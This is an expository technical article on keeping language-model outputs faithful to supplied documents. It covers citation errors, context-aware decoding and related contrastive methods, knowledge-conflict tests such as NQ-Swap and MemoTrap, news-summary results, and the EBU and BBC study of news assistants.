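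Long answers give a model more opportunities to depart from its source. One of Cheng and colleagues' tests gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and instructs it to answer using only that document. The best of the 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 74.2%, ahead of the newer Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%. The task requires no search, so better retrieval could not have raised these scores.

### Citations that don't support their claims

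Citations let a reader check an answer, but a real source may not support the claim attached to it. Fan and colleagues describe a model that cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

They measured the two kinds of citation failure separately for questions about research papers. A claim can fail on both counts.

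| Model | Source missing or misdescribed | Content not supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed most of the invented references but left many unsupported claims, partly because the models could not open the PDFs they found and so often cited papers without reading the full text. Opus cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often. This may explain part of the gap between them, since encyclopedia articles are easier to open and summarise correctly.

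The judge is less reliable on content than on whether a source exists. In a check of about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 97.0% of the time on references and 87.9% on content. The two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content decisions, so some of these cases are hard for people too. Judge errors could shift the rates by several points, but they could not account for half of GPT-5.2's claims.

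Errors can also carry over from one reply to the next, because the model's earlier answers become part of its input. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared in later ones. For the research questions with search, a reader who checked only that each cited work exists would miss at least three quarters of Opus's failures and almost nine in ten of GPT-5.2's.

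## Contrasting the model with and without the document

A model sometimes gives a wrong answer from memory even when the document in its prompt contains the right one. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) address this with context-aware decoding (CAD), which favours tokens that the document makes more probable.

One example is the question of how many football World Cups Argentina has won. The document in the prompt lists victories in 1978, 1986 and 2022, so the answer is three. LLaMA still answers "Two", partly because its training data is out of date.

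### From mutual information to a decoding rule

The rule starts from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more likely two things are to occur together than they would be if they were unrelated. Here the two things are the document c and the next token y, given the question x:

PMI(y, c) = log [p(y | c, x) / p(y | x)]

Both probabilities also depend on the part of the answer already written, which these formulas leave out. The PMI is positive if the document makes the token more probable, negative if it makes it less probable, and zero if it makes no difference. CAD takes the ratio inside the logarithm, raises it to the power α, and multiplies the token's ordinary probability by the result:

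p_CAD(y) ∝ p(y | c, x) × [p(y | c, x) / p(y | x)]^α

In logarithms, the right-hand side is (1 + α) log p(y | c, x) − α log p(y | x). A log-probability is a logit minus a constant that is the same for every token in the distribution, and such constants do not affect a softmax. The rule therefore becomes

p_CAD = softmax[(1 + α) × z_with − α × z_without]

where z_with and z_without are the logits with and without the document. This is the same formula that O'Brien and Lewis used for a large and a small model. The expert is now the model with the document, and the amateur is the same model without it. The two always share a vocabulary, and any difference between their predictions comes from the prompt.

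Suppose the model gives these invented probabilities for the first token of the World Cup answer. The last three columns are calculated using only these two tokens.

| Next token | Without document | With document | Ratio | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| two | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 56% | 33% | 16% |
| three | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 44% | 67% | 84% |

The document already quadruples the probability of "three", but "two" is still more likely. A contrast strength of about 0.12 is enough to reverse the order. The program then adds the chosen token to both versions of the text and repeats the calculation for the next token, so each token takes two runs of the model.

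If the document is irrelevant to a token, the distributions with and without it are equal, so the rule has no effect for any value of α. This should be true of many grammatical words.

However, the published rule has no plausibility constraint, so it can promote words that are merely prominent in the document. Suppose the token "1986" has a probability of 0.02 with the document and 0.0001 without it. Its ratio is 200, which gives it a weight of 4 at α = 1, compared with 1.6 for "three". At α = 0.5, "three" ranks above "1986", with a weight of 0.8 compared with 0.28. A plausibility constraint with β = 0.1 would remove "1986" at either value of α.

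### The same rule in image generation

Image generators use almost the same formula. A diffusion model creates an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) estimate the noise once with a label, such as a breed of dog, and once without it. They then combine the two as

(1 + w) × estimate with label − w × estimate without label

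A larger w produces images that fit the label more clearly but vary less.

They explain the rule with Bayes' theorem, which also gives another way to read CAD:

p(y | c, x) / p(y | x) = p(c | y, x) / p(c | x)

The document raises the probability of a token by the same factor as the token raises the probability of the document. Someone who saw only the answer "three" would think it more likely that the document mentioned a third victory. The contrast therefore favours answers from which one could guess the document. Ho and Salimans warn that inverting an imperfect generative model in this way may not give a good classifier.

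Image models have to be trained for this by sometimes leaving out the label. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* that language models don't, because they can already continue a text whose beginning is missing. They used the rule to emphasise the prompt in general, at a strength equivalent to α = 0.5. LLaMA-7B's accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, rose from 73.6% to 81.3%. Accuracy on closed-book TriviaQA fell by 1.5 to 3.3 points across all four LLaMA sizes. Both results make sense, since the last word of a passage depends heavily on the text before it, while a trivia question doesn't contain its own answer.

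### Two tests of knowledge conflict

To test whether a model follows a document, researchers need questions whose answer in the document differs from the one in the model's parametric knowledge. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, developed a way to produce these questions automatically, which is the basis of the NQ-Swap test. A program selects items from Natural Questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place, then replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with another answer of the same type from the dataset.

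For example, one question asks whom the United States fought in the First World War. The original passage says the country declared war on Germany, and the counterfactual passage replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan". A model scores a point for answering "Taiwan".

Some swaps make little sense. One altered passage states that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile". Longpre and colleagues checked 80 to 100 passages of each kind by marking the words that answered the question. Their answers matched the expected ones for 82% of the altered passages and 91% of the originals, so even a careful reader would fall well short of a perfect score.

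MemoTrap uses an instruction instead of a document. One item contains an instruction to write a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the beginning, "Absence makes the heart grow". The model should write "heavy" instead of the familiar "fonder". CAD gives the amateur only the beginning of the proverb, without the instruction.

The 936 MemoTrap items come from a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023). Most model families did steadily worse on MemoTrap as model size increased, and GPT-4 scored below chance. McKenzie and colleagues also note that the task is flawed because it marks a model wrong for writing "fonder", even though the model might be starting a longer sentence that does end in "heavy".

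### Results from 2023

Shi and colleagues tested eight models on both sets and on unedited Natural Questions, with the relevant document in the prompt. They used greedy decoding and α = 1. The table gives exact matches for six of the models, first with ordinary decoding and then with CAD.

| Model | NQ-Swap | MemoTrap | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-13B | 18.8% → 36.9% | 32.5% → 44.5% | 29.2% → 32.2% |
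| OPT-30B | 14.7% → 29.0% | 28.4% → 41.0% | 29.4% → 35.5% |
| LLaMA-13B | 11.7% → 36.7% | 23.8% → 57.1% | 22.3% → 33.6% |
| LLaMA-30B | 9.6% → 37.7% | 25.8% → 50.6% | 23.8% → 34.0% |
| FLAN-T5 3B | 71.4% → 73.3% | 69.2% → 72.2% | 81.8% → 80.3% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0% → 77.1% | 82.0% → 88.7% | 85.5% → 82.5% |

Context-aware decoding (CAD) almost quadrupled LLaMA-30B's score on NQ-Swap. FLAN-T5 11B, a smaller model trained to follow instructions, scored nearly twice as high with ordinary decoding as LLaMA-30B did with CAD. CAD raised FLAN-T5's NQ-Swap score by only 4.1 points and lowered its score on unedited questions by 3.0.

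Shi and colleagues attribute that loss to FLAN-T5's training, which included Natural Questions. This training probably also helped it on NQ-Swap, which pairs the same questions with different passages. Longpre and colleagues had already taught T5, the model on which FLAN-T5 is based, to follow its passage by adding altered passages to its training data. On new questions with familiar answers, the share of cases in which T5 gave the original answer rather than the swapped one fell from 27.1% to 1.9%.

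The LLaMA results probably overstate how often a model answers from memory instead of the document. Even on unedited questions, where the two usually agree, LLaMA-30B matched the reference answer only 23.8% of the time. Many of its failures must have had other causes, such as misreading the passage or writing a whole sentence where the reference has two words. CAD added 10.2 points on these questions, so some of its gain on NQ-Swap may also come from fixing such problems.

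Results with a different prompt support this. In *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding*, Zhao, Monti and colleagues (2024) built a similar set of swapped passages and put five worked examples in each prompt. With ordinary decoding, Llama-65B gave the swapped answer 59.3% of the time. The models and questions are not identical, but the gap between 9.6% and 59.3% is large enough to suggest that the prompt matters a great deal.

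In the same test, CAD raised Llama-65B's score by 1.2 points but lowered the scores of three other models by 1.0 to 4.5 points. These figures are weaker evidence because Zhao and colleagues had to write their own version of CAD, and their results seem to contain an error. On TriviaQA, they report a CAD score of exactly 24.51% for both OPT-66B and Llama-65B, which scored 62.4% and 74.8% with ordinary decoding. Two unrelated models are unlikely to fall to the same score, so a programming or copying error is a more plausible explanation than a flaw in the method.

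### Model size and contrast strength

A larger model has more memorised answers to fall back on, even if it reads a document better. Longpre and colleagues trained versions of T5 with 60 million to 11 billion parameters. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the smallest model gave the original answer in under 15% of the cases where it gave either that answer or the one substituted in the document. The largest did so in at least 50%.

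Shi and colleagues found that CAD's gains on NQ-Swap and MemoTrap grew with model size across OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. This would make the method more useful as models improve. The results for the largest models are less clear, because the gain on NQ-Swap fell from 18.1 points for OPT-13B to 14.3 for OPT-30B, while for LLaMA it rose from 25.0 points to 28.1.

A better prompt can also reduce the effect of model size. According to *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), a single worked example stopped or eventually reversed the decline in performance as models grew larger on every task in the contest that produced MemoTrap.

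Shi and colleagues found that a contrast strength of α = 0.5 worked reliably across their tasks, including news summaries, and that higher values helped further when the document contradicted the model. In *Accept or Repair*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with six newer instruction-tuned models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. Compared with ordinary sampling, CAD raised the average score on counterfactual passages by 3.7 points at α = 0.25, 5.9 at 0.5, 7.8 at 1 and 8.0 at 2. Doubling α from 1 to 2 therefore added only 0.2 points on these passages, and it made the loss on ordinary passages much worse.

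These gains are much smaller than those reported for LLaMA in 2023. On NQ-Swap alone, CAD at α = 1 raised the average token F1 from 56.9 to 62.4. The scores are not directly comparable because F1 is more lenient than exact match, but the modest gain is consistent with the earlier result for FLAN-T5. CAD has fewer errors to correct in models that already follow instructions well.

### Choosing what to subtract

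Removing the document to create the amateur also changes the form of the prompt, so the contrast may reflect the effect of having any passage at all as well as the content of this one. An alternative is to give the amateur an irrelevant passage.

Zhao and colleagues combine three predictions from the same model:

z = z_without + α × (z_relevant − z_irrelevant)

In the paper's example, the retrieved passage supports "Nanjing", but the model's training makes "Taipei" more likely. Taipei is still the more likely answer when the model is given an irrelevant passage, so subtracting the scores from that case lowers Taipei and raises Nanjing.

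For the fixed strength, they used α = 1. At that value, if the irrelevant passage had no effect, z_irrelevant would equal z_without and the formula would reduce to z_relevant, which is ordinary decoding with the document. Any benefit must therefore come from the irrelevant passage distorting the predictions. This may be why the gains on swapped passages were small, at 0.7 to 2.4 points over ordinary decoding, including results where α varied with the model's confidence.

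The choice of irrelevant passage made little difference. With Llama-2-70B, Zhao and colleagues tried a random passage, a fixed text without useful information, the same text with its words shuffled, and the passage whose embedding was furthest from the relevant passage's. The most distant passage did best on all three question sets, but the best and worst choices were never more than about two points apart, so a fixed text is nearly as good and simpler to use.

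A third option keeps the passage and changes the instruction. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Instructive Decoding*, subtract the predictions that a model makes under a distorted instruction:

z = z_original − ε × z_distorted

Under greedy decoding, this is equivalent to the CAD formula with ε = α / (1 + α), because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest. The variants tested included shortening and shuffling the instruction, removing it, replacing it with random words, and telling the model to respond with the opposite of what the user asks. On 119 varied language tasks, the opposite instruction gave the best overall result for each of the four models in the main comparison, raising ROUGE-L by 1.1 to 1.4 points.

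Lee and colleagues adapted this idea to documents by telling the amateur to answer from its own knowledge and ignore the passage. They compared the three kinds of amateur using the CAD formula, tuning the strength separately for each. FaithEval, in the last column, has multiple-choice questions with passages that support a false option. The NQ-Swap scores are token F1 and the FaithEval scores are accuracy, both averaged over the six models.

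| What the amateur receives | NQ-Swap | FaithEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No contrast | 56.9 | 63.6% |
| The question alone (CAD) | 62.4 | 73.7% |
| The question and an unrelated passage | 61.0 | 71.1% |
| The passage and an instruction to ignore it | 64.3 | 67.8% |

All three helped on both tests. The instruction to ignore the passage worked best when the model had to write the answer, and removing the passage worked best when it had to choose an option. In one NQ-Swap item, the question is who voices Hiccup in *How to Train Your Dragon 2*, and the passage has been altered to name Neal Dahlen. Llama-3.1-8B named the real actor, Jay Baruchel, both with ordinary sampling and with CAD. Subtracting the predictions made under the instruction to ignore the passage produced "Neal Dahlen".

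A stricter prompt provides some of the benefit without any contrast. Telling the model to use only the passage, even if it contradicts what the model learned in training, raised the NQ-Swap score to 60.3. The gain was much smaller on FaithEval, where accuracy rose only to 64.8%. Adding CAD to this prompt raised the results to 64.7 on NQ-Swap and 75.1% on FaithEval, so the two methods partly complement each other.

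*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) avoids subtraction by adding a bonus to the logits of selected tokens so that the output fits the document better. In one version, the size of the bonus depends on how much the predictions with and without the document differ, so both sets of predictions are still needed.

### When the document is wrong

Every gain on NQ-Swap means that the model's output is more faithful to the passage but less factual. Another question in Lee and colleagues' tests was when Ireland gained its independence from England. In the altered passage, most of Ireland left the United Kingdom in 1971. With ordinary sampling, Qwen3-8B answered 1922, the answer in the original passage. With CAD it answered 1971, which counted as correct on the benchmark.

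The formula amplifies the document's effect whether the document corrects the model or introduces an error. Suppose a newer model knows about Argentina's third World Cup, but the system retrieves an article from 2021 that mentions only two. Without the article, the model gives "three" a probability of 0.8 and "two" 0.1. With it, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.5. The earlier example used the same numbers, except that the two probabilities without the document were swapped. At α = 1, "two" gets about 93% of the probability, compared with 56% under ordinary decoding.

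Parametric knowledge can sometimes protect a model from a bad document. Longpre and colleagues made absurd passages by replacing an answer with one of a different type, such as a date with an organisation's name. When the original answer was a date or number and the replacement was a name, T5 kept the original at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training data. They suggest that this could help protect against people who plant false documents in a search index. CAD would weaken that protection, because it subtracts the predictions the model makes from memory.

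Zhao and colleagues object to treating the document as inherently reliable, because a retriever can return inaccurate text. CAD is easier to justify when the document defines the right answer, as the current refund policy does for a company assistant, than when an assistant searches the open web.

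## Results on news summaries and news answers

Context-aware decoding suits news summaries better than open questions, because a summary's faithfulness depends only on the supplied article. Most tests use two English-language news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and the differences between them affect nearly every score.

CNN/DailyMail pairs each article with a summary of several sentences taken from the article's highlights (*Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, 2026). These sentences often repeat the article word for word (*Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, 2026). XSum pairs each of its 226,711 BBC articles with a single sentence that gives the main point in new words.

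The XSum references often contain details that the article text doesn't support, because each reference is the opening sentence of the BBC article, and the dataset's creators removed that sentence from the text. For example, if an article opens with "A 34-year-old teacher from Leeds has won the lottery" and afterwards refers only to "Ms Khan", nothing in the remaining text supports her age, job or town.

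Models trained on such pairs learn to guess ages and towns, and ROUGE rewards the lucky guesses.

### A penalty that applies only under uncertainty

Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, tried a contrast on news summaries before context-aware decoding existed. They suspected that an uncertain model falls back on words that were common in its training data, whatever the article says. Their rule penalises such words, but only when the model is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token distribution:

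H = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x)

The score of a token y is then

score(y) = log p(y | x) − λ × log p(y), if H ≥ τ

score(y) = log p(y | x), otherwise

Here x is the article, λ is the strength of the penalty and τ is the entropy at which it starts to apply. A separate language model computes p(y) without access to the article. Both probabilities also depend on the summary so far.

As an invented example, suppose an article reports a six-year prison sentence and the summary so far ends with "jailed for". The summariser gives "four" a probability of 0.20 and "six" 0.15, and spreads the rest over many other tokens. Without the article, the language model gives "four" 0.30 and "six" 0.10. Ordinary decoding ranks "four" above "six". With λ = 0.66, dividing each of the summariser's probabilities by the language model's probability raised to the power λ gives about 0.44 for "four" and 0.69 for "six",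 so "six" ranks higher. With λ = 0.13, "four" still ranks higher.

Van der Poel and colleagues chose these two values of λ for their two summarisers. They used the stronger penalty for BART, a pretrained model fine-tuned on XSum, and the weaker one for a transformer trained only on XSum. At a single position, these penalties rank tokens as context-aware decoding does with contrast strengths α of about 1.9 and 0.15. The entropy threshold was about 3.6 for both models, the entropy of an even choice among roughly 37 tokens.

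The evidence for the link with uncertainty comes from 500 reference summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words. In one model, the average entropy was 3.11 at the first token of an unsupported passage and 2.39 at supported tokens. In the other, it was 4.20 at the first unsupported token and either 3.69 or 3.81 at supported tokens (the paper's text and table give different values). Later tokens in an unsupported passage had almost ordinary entropy. This makes sense, since a model that has begun a wrong name can usually finish it easily. A correction therefore has to come at the first token.

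However, the threshold looks too low for the second model. Its average entropy at supported tokens was already above 3.6, so the penalty probably applied to many words that needed no correction.

The effects on generated summaries were small. The table gives scores out of 100, first for ordinary beam search and then for beam search with the penalty. FACTScore and FactCC are classifiers that estimate whether the article supports the summary.

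| Measure | Transformer | BART |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-L | 25.2 → 24.9 | 37.2 → 37.2 |
| FACTScore | 15.5 → 16.7 | 12.6 → 12.8 |
| FactCC | 22.1 → 19.3 | 23.2 → 22.7 |

The two classifiers give conflicting results on whether the penalty helped. Van der Poel and colleagues trust FACTScore more because its underlying model was trained on XSum, while FactCC's was trained on CNN/DailyMail. That is a fair reason, but even FACTScore rose by only 0.2 points for BART, the better summariser.

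Van der Poel and colleagues also measured how the penalty changed the scores of the marked words in the 500 references. For the transformer, the average score fell by 0.50 for unsupported tokens and 0.35 for supported ones. For BART, both averages fell by 0.07, although the average for the first tokens of unsupported passages fell by 0.13. This test is weaker than it looks because they had chosen λ and τ partly to lower the scores of those first tokens on the same 500 summaries.

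They did not ask people to judge the new summaries, and their printed example shows why that would have been useful. The article is about a driver who killed a motorcyclist. The transformer's ordinary summary mentions the death of one man, but adding the penalty changes this to a crash that killed "a couple". The penalty slightly improved BART's summary by replacing "man" with "drink-driver", which fits the article.

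### Context-aware decoding on the same datasets

Shi and colleagues reported much larger gains in the paper that introduced context-aware decoding. They applied the contrast at every token, with α = 0.5, and gave the amateur only the instruction to summarise. The table compares nucleus sampling with and without the contrast.

| Model | CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L | CNN/DailyMail, FactKB | XSum, ROUGE-L | XSum, FactKB |
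| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-13B | 22.0 → 27.4 | 77.8 → 84.1 | 16.4 → 18.2 | 47.2 → 64.9 |
| OPT-30B | 22.2 → 28.4 | 81.7 → 87.0 | 17.4 → 19.5 | 38.2 → 45.6 |
| GPT-Neo 3B | 24.3 → 27.7 | 80.5 → 87.5 | 17.6 → 18.1 | 54.0 → 65.1 |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 18.7 → 24.5 | 68.3 → 77.5 | 14.9 → 19.0 | 42.2 → 63.3 |
| LLaMA-13B | 27.1 → 32.6 | 80.2 → 90.8 | 19.0 → 21.1 | 53.5 → 73.4 |
| LLaMA-30B | 25.8 → 31.8 | 76.8 → 87.8 | 18.7 → 22.0 | 47.7 → 66.4 |
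| FLAN-T5 3B | 25.5 → 26.1 | 90.2 → 93.9 | 18.8 → 19.5 | 31.9 → 35.9 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 25.4 → 27.1 | 90.4 → 93.1 | 19.4 → 20.0 | 29.8 → 35.0 |

Every score rose, but as with the knowledge conflicts, the gains were smaller for FLAN-T5, the only model family in the table trained to follow instructions. The paper's abstract reports a 14.3% improvement in factuality for LLaMA on CNN/DailyMail. This is a relative figure, as LLaMA-30B's FactKB score rose 11 points, from 76.8 to 87.8.

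In December 2023, Xu independently repeated the news experiments with eight models, six of which were not in the original experiments. The main results used α = 0.3. The table gives FactKB scores.

| Model | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 85.8 → 90.9 | 38.9 → 53.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.6 → 84.9 | 47.2 → 58.1 |
| MPT-7B | 86.2 → 90.4 | 56.2 → 63.6 |
| MPT-7B-Instruct | 89.2 → 94.0 | 51.5 → 62.6 |
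| Mistral-7B | 78.5 → 84.0 | 43.0 → 51.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 93.1 → 95.6 | 55.7 → 63.4 |
| FLAN-T5 3B | 86.0 → 85.6 | 53.3 → 55.6 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 82.3 → 81.8 | 54.8 → 54.9 |

FactKB scores improved for six of the eight models on CNN/DailyMail and for all eight on XSum, though FLAN-T5 11B barely changed on either. ROUGE rose for every model on CNN/DailyMail but for only five on XSum (the paper's text lists six). The reproduction supports the original claim for most models, but with smaller gains than in the original results.

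FactKB scores also depend heavily on the set-up. With ordinary sampling on XSum, FLAN-T5 11B scored 29.8 in Shi and colleagues' test and 54.8 in Xu's. This 25-point difference is larger than any gain from contrastive decoding in either table. It presumably comes from the prompts and sampling settings, so only comparisons within one study are very informative.

Xu also tested query-focused summarisation, where the summary must answer a question about the document. This is closer to what a retrieval system does. The datasets were Debatepedia, which has questions and arguments from an encyclopedia of debates, and PubMedQA, which has biomedical questions with research texts. The table gives averages over the eight models at three contrast strengths, where α = 0 is ordinary sampling.

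| Dataset | ROUGE-L at α = 0 / 0.3 / 0.5 | FactKB at α = 0 / 0.3 / 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CNN/DailyMail | 25.8 / 27.4 / 27.3 | 85.2 / 88.4 / 87.7 |
| XSum | 19.7 / 19.9 / 19.4 | 50.1 / 58.0 / 58.1 |
| Debatepedia | 13.8 / 13.1 / 13.0 | 32.7 / 38.1 / 38.7 |
| PubMedQA | 24.0 / 23.4 / 23.1 | 89.1 / 91.7 / 93.3 |

On the two query-focused sets, ROUGE fell as FactKB rose. FLAN-T5 11B had the sharpest trade-off on Debatepedia, where FactKB rose from 33.9 to 43.0 while ROUGE-L fell from 18.6 to 14.5. Xu suggests that the references in these sets use few of the document's own words, so a method that keeps the output close to the document will match them less well. The summaries may also have become less useful as answers, and we cannot tell these two explanations apart from ROUGE scores.

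Both studies compared the contrast only with sampling, so the gain may have another explanation. Without the article, a model often cannot reliably predict the next name or number, so its probabilities there may be spread fairly evenly. If z_without is the same for every plausible token, the rule reduces to softmax[(1 + α) × z_with]. This is ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1/(1 + α), or 0.67 when α = 0.5. Some of the gain could therefore come from drawing fewer improbable tokens, which a lower temperature would achieve without a second run of the model. Huang and Chen's closed-book results make this a serious possibility, because the benefit of contrast disappeared under greedy decoding.

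### Automatic scores and human readers

ROUGE is poor evidence about faithfulness on XSum. Van der Poel and colleagues cite a correlation of only 0.17 between ROUGE-2 and factuality on that dataset (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Shi and colleagues chose FactKB because it had agreed better with human judgements on these datasets. But that agreement was on ordinary summaries, and it may not hold for summaries from a method that favours the article's words.

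Results from *Context-Fidelity Boosting* suggest that FactKB gives much higher scores to text that reuses the article's words. The simplest version of the method gives the same fixed bonus to every token that appears in the article, whether or not the token makes sense at that point in the output. The table gives FactKB scores for context-aware decoding (CAD) and for this fixed bonus.

| Model | CNN/DailyMail, CAD | CNN/DailyMail, bonus | XSum, CAD | XSum, bonus |
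| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4 | 95.4 | 39.2 | 54.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 97.3 | 98.9 | 26.9 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.6 | 95.2 | 45.8 | 66.3 |

The bonus scored about the same on CNN/DailyMail and 15 to 27 points higher on XSum. Copying words from the article often keeps a summary faithful to it, so these scores may reflect a real improvement. But a summary can take every word from the article and still attribute a statement to the wrong person.

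Human ratings would be stronger evidence, but few exist. For *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, three annotators rated outputs for 100 CNN/DailyMail articles and 100 NQ-Swap questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Context-aware decoding averaged 3.82 for faithfulness. AdaCAD, a variant that adjusts the contrast strength automatically, averaged 4.03, and the most elaborate version of the bonus averaged 4.31.

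On CNN/DailyMail, context-aware decoding scored 7 to 11 points higher than AdaCAD with the FactKB classifier, the reverse of the annotators' order. The two rankings don't necessarily conflict, because the human averages also include NQ-Swap, where AdaCAD gave more correct answers. The annotators did not rate ordinary decoding, so their ratings can't show whether readers find summaries generated with contrast more faithful than those generated without it.

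### Summaries from newer models

Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) provide a better comparison with ordinary decoding in *PrefixNLI*. They tested small Llama 3 models trained to follow instructions on summarising 2,500 articles from each dataset, and used MiniCheck, a trained classifier, to decide whether the article supported each summary sentence.

They also tested their own method, in which a second model with 1 billion parameters checks the summary as it is being written. For each likely next token, this model estimates the probability p that the article supports the text up to and including that token. If p is below 0.5, the method adds a multiple of log(p / (1 − p)), which is negative, to the token's logit. In one example, this corrects a former goalkeeper's first name from "Jeremy" to "Nicky".

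| Model and method | XSum, sentences supported | CNN/DailyMail, sentences supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1B, ordinary | 66.7% | 71.7% |
| 1B, context-aware decoding | 70.1% | 75.5% |
| 1B, checker | 74.8% | 79.2% |
| 3B, ordinary | 76.2% | 80.1% |
| 3B, checker | 82.4% | 85.8% |
| 8B, ordinary | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| 8B, checker | 87.0% | 90.8% |

Context-aware decoding raised the share of supported sentences by 3.4 points on XSum and 3.8 on CNN/DailyMail. GPT-4.1, which Harary and colleagues used as a second judge, also rated these summaries as more faithful, so the improvement is not specific to FactKB. The improvement is modest, though, and using the 3B model without contrast gave better results on both datasets and was faster in their tests.

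The checker did better than the contrast, although MiniCheck may favour it somewhat. Both the checker and MiniCheck were trained to judge whether a text supports a statement, so they may miss some of the same errors. ROUGE-L results again differed between the two datasets. With the checker, the 1B model's score rose from 18.9 to 19.8 on CNN/DailyMail and fell from 14.4 to 13.6 on XSum. Harary and colleagues attribute the fall to unsupported details in the XSum references.

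MiniCheck still classified about 18% of the plain 8B model's sentences on XSum and 12% on CNN/DailyMail as unsupported. These rates include the classifier's mistakes and come from a small model, so they are a poor guide to the strongest models. Cheng and colleagues' test with long supplied documents is a closer guide to those. In that test, even the best models made such errors in late 2025, although the documents were much longer than a typical news article and the requests were more varied.

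Contrast remains largely untested on news summaries with those models. In early 2025, *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* still used Llama 2 for its comparison on CNN/DailyMail, and a year later *Context-Fidelity Boosting* tested models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Judging by the results on knowledge conflicts, the gains would probably be small.

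### The EBU and BBC study of news assistants

People who ask a chatbot about the news usually don't supply an article, so the chatbot has to find sources, choose among them and report them correctly. It can therefore make more kinds of errors than when it summarizes a supplied article. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, jointly ran the largest journalist-led test of such answers.

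For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions from real audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked the questions in 14 languages in May and June 2025. In each prompt, they also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each of five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, added opinion, and context.

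Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had at least a minor one. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. An answer had a sourcing issue if the cited page didn't support it, if it cited nothing, or if it described its source wrongly. A true answer could therefore have a sourcing issue, so the 45% is not the share of false answers.

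| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini accounts for much of the overall rate of significant issues. Without it, that rate would be about 34%, and the rate of sourcing issues would be about 18%. But all four assistants, including Gemini, had significant accuracy issues in 18–22% of their answers, so a reader could not have judged accuracy from the quality of the citations.

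Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had significant errors in the quotes. The rate ranged from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. Perplexity's answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham contained two quotes that the BBC could not find anywhere. A third quote kept most of the original meaning but changed the speaker's words from "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions".

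Results varied widely with the type of question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Assistants did worst on fast-developing events, partly because they combined articles from different dates.

### Which of these errors contrast could reach

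The examples from the EBU and BBC include both unfaithful answers and faithful answers based on bad sources. Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited described the tariffs as punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. The right information was in the source, so a method that gives the source more weight might have helped.

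Copilot made a different mistake in an answer about bird flu, where it described a vaccine trial as under way based on a BBC article from 2006. Following that article more closely would only have reinforced the error. Copilot needed a newer source, or at least needed to account for the article's date.

Some cases are harder to classify. At the end of May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer even included the date of his death. An out-of-date memory could explain this, and contrastive decoding might then have helped if the retrieved text named Leo. But poor retrieval could also explain it, since Copilot cited the Dutch Wikipedia page on Francis and ChatGPT cited a Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle.

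Yle had asked for its own material in the prompt, which may explain that odd citation. The same instruction, which ordinary users rarely add, probably caused other sourcing errors, since an assistant that couldn't find a suitable page from the named broadcaster might have cited an unsuitable one. The raters also worked for organisations with a stake in how assistants treat their journalism, and the study didn't compare the assistants' answers with, for example, those people found through a search engine. These limitations are reasons to treat 45% as a rough figure, but they don't explain errors such as naming the wrong pope.

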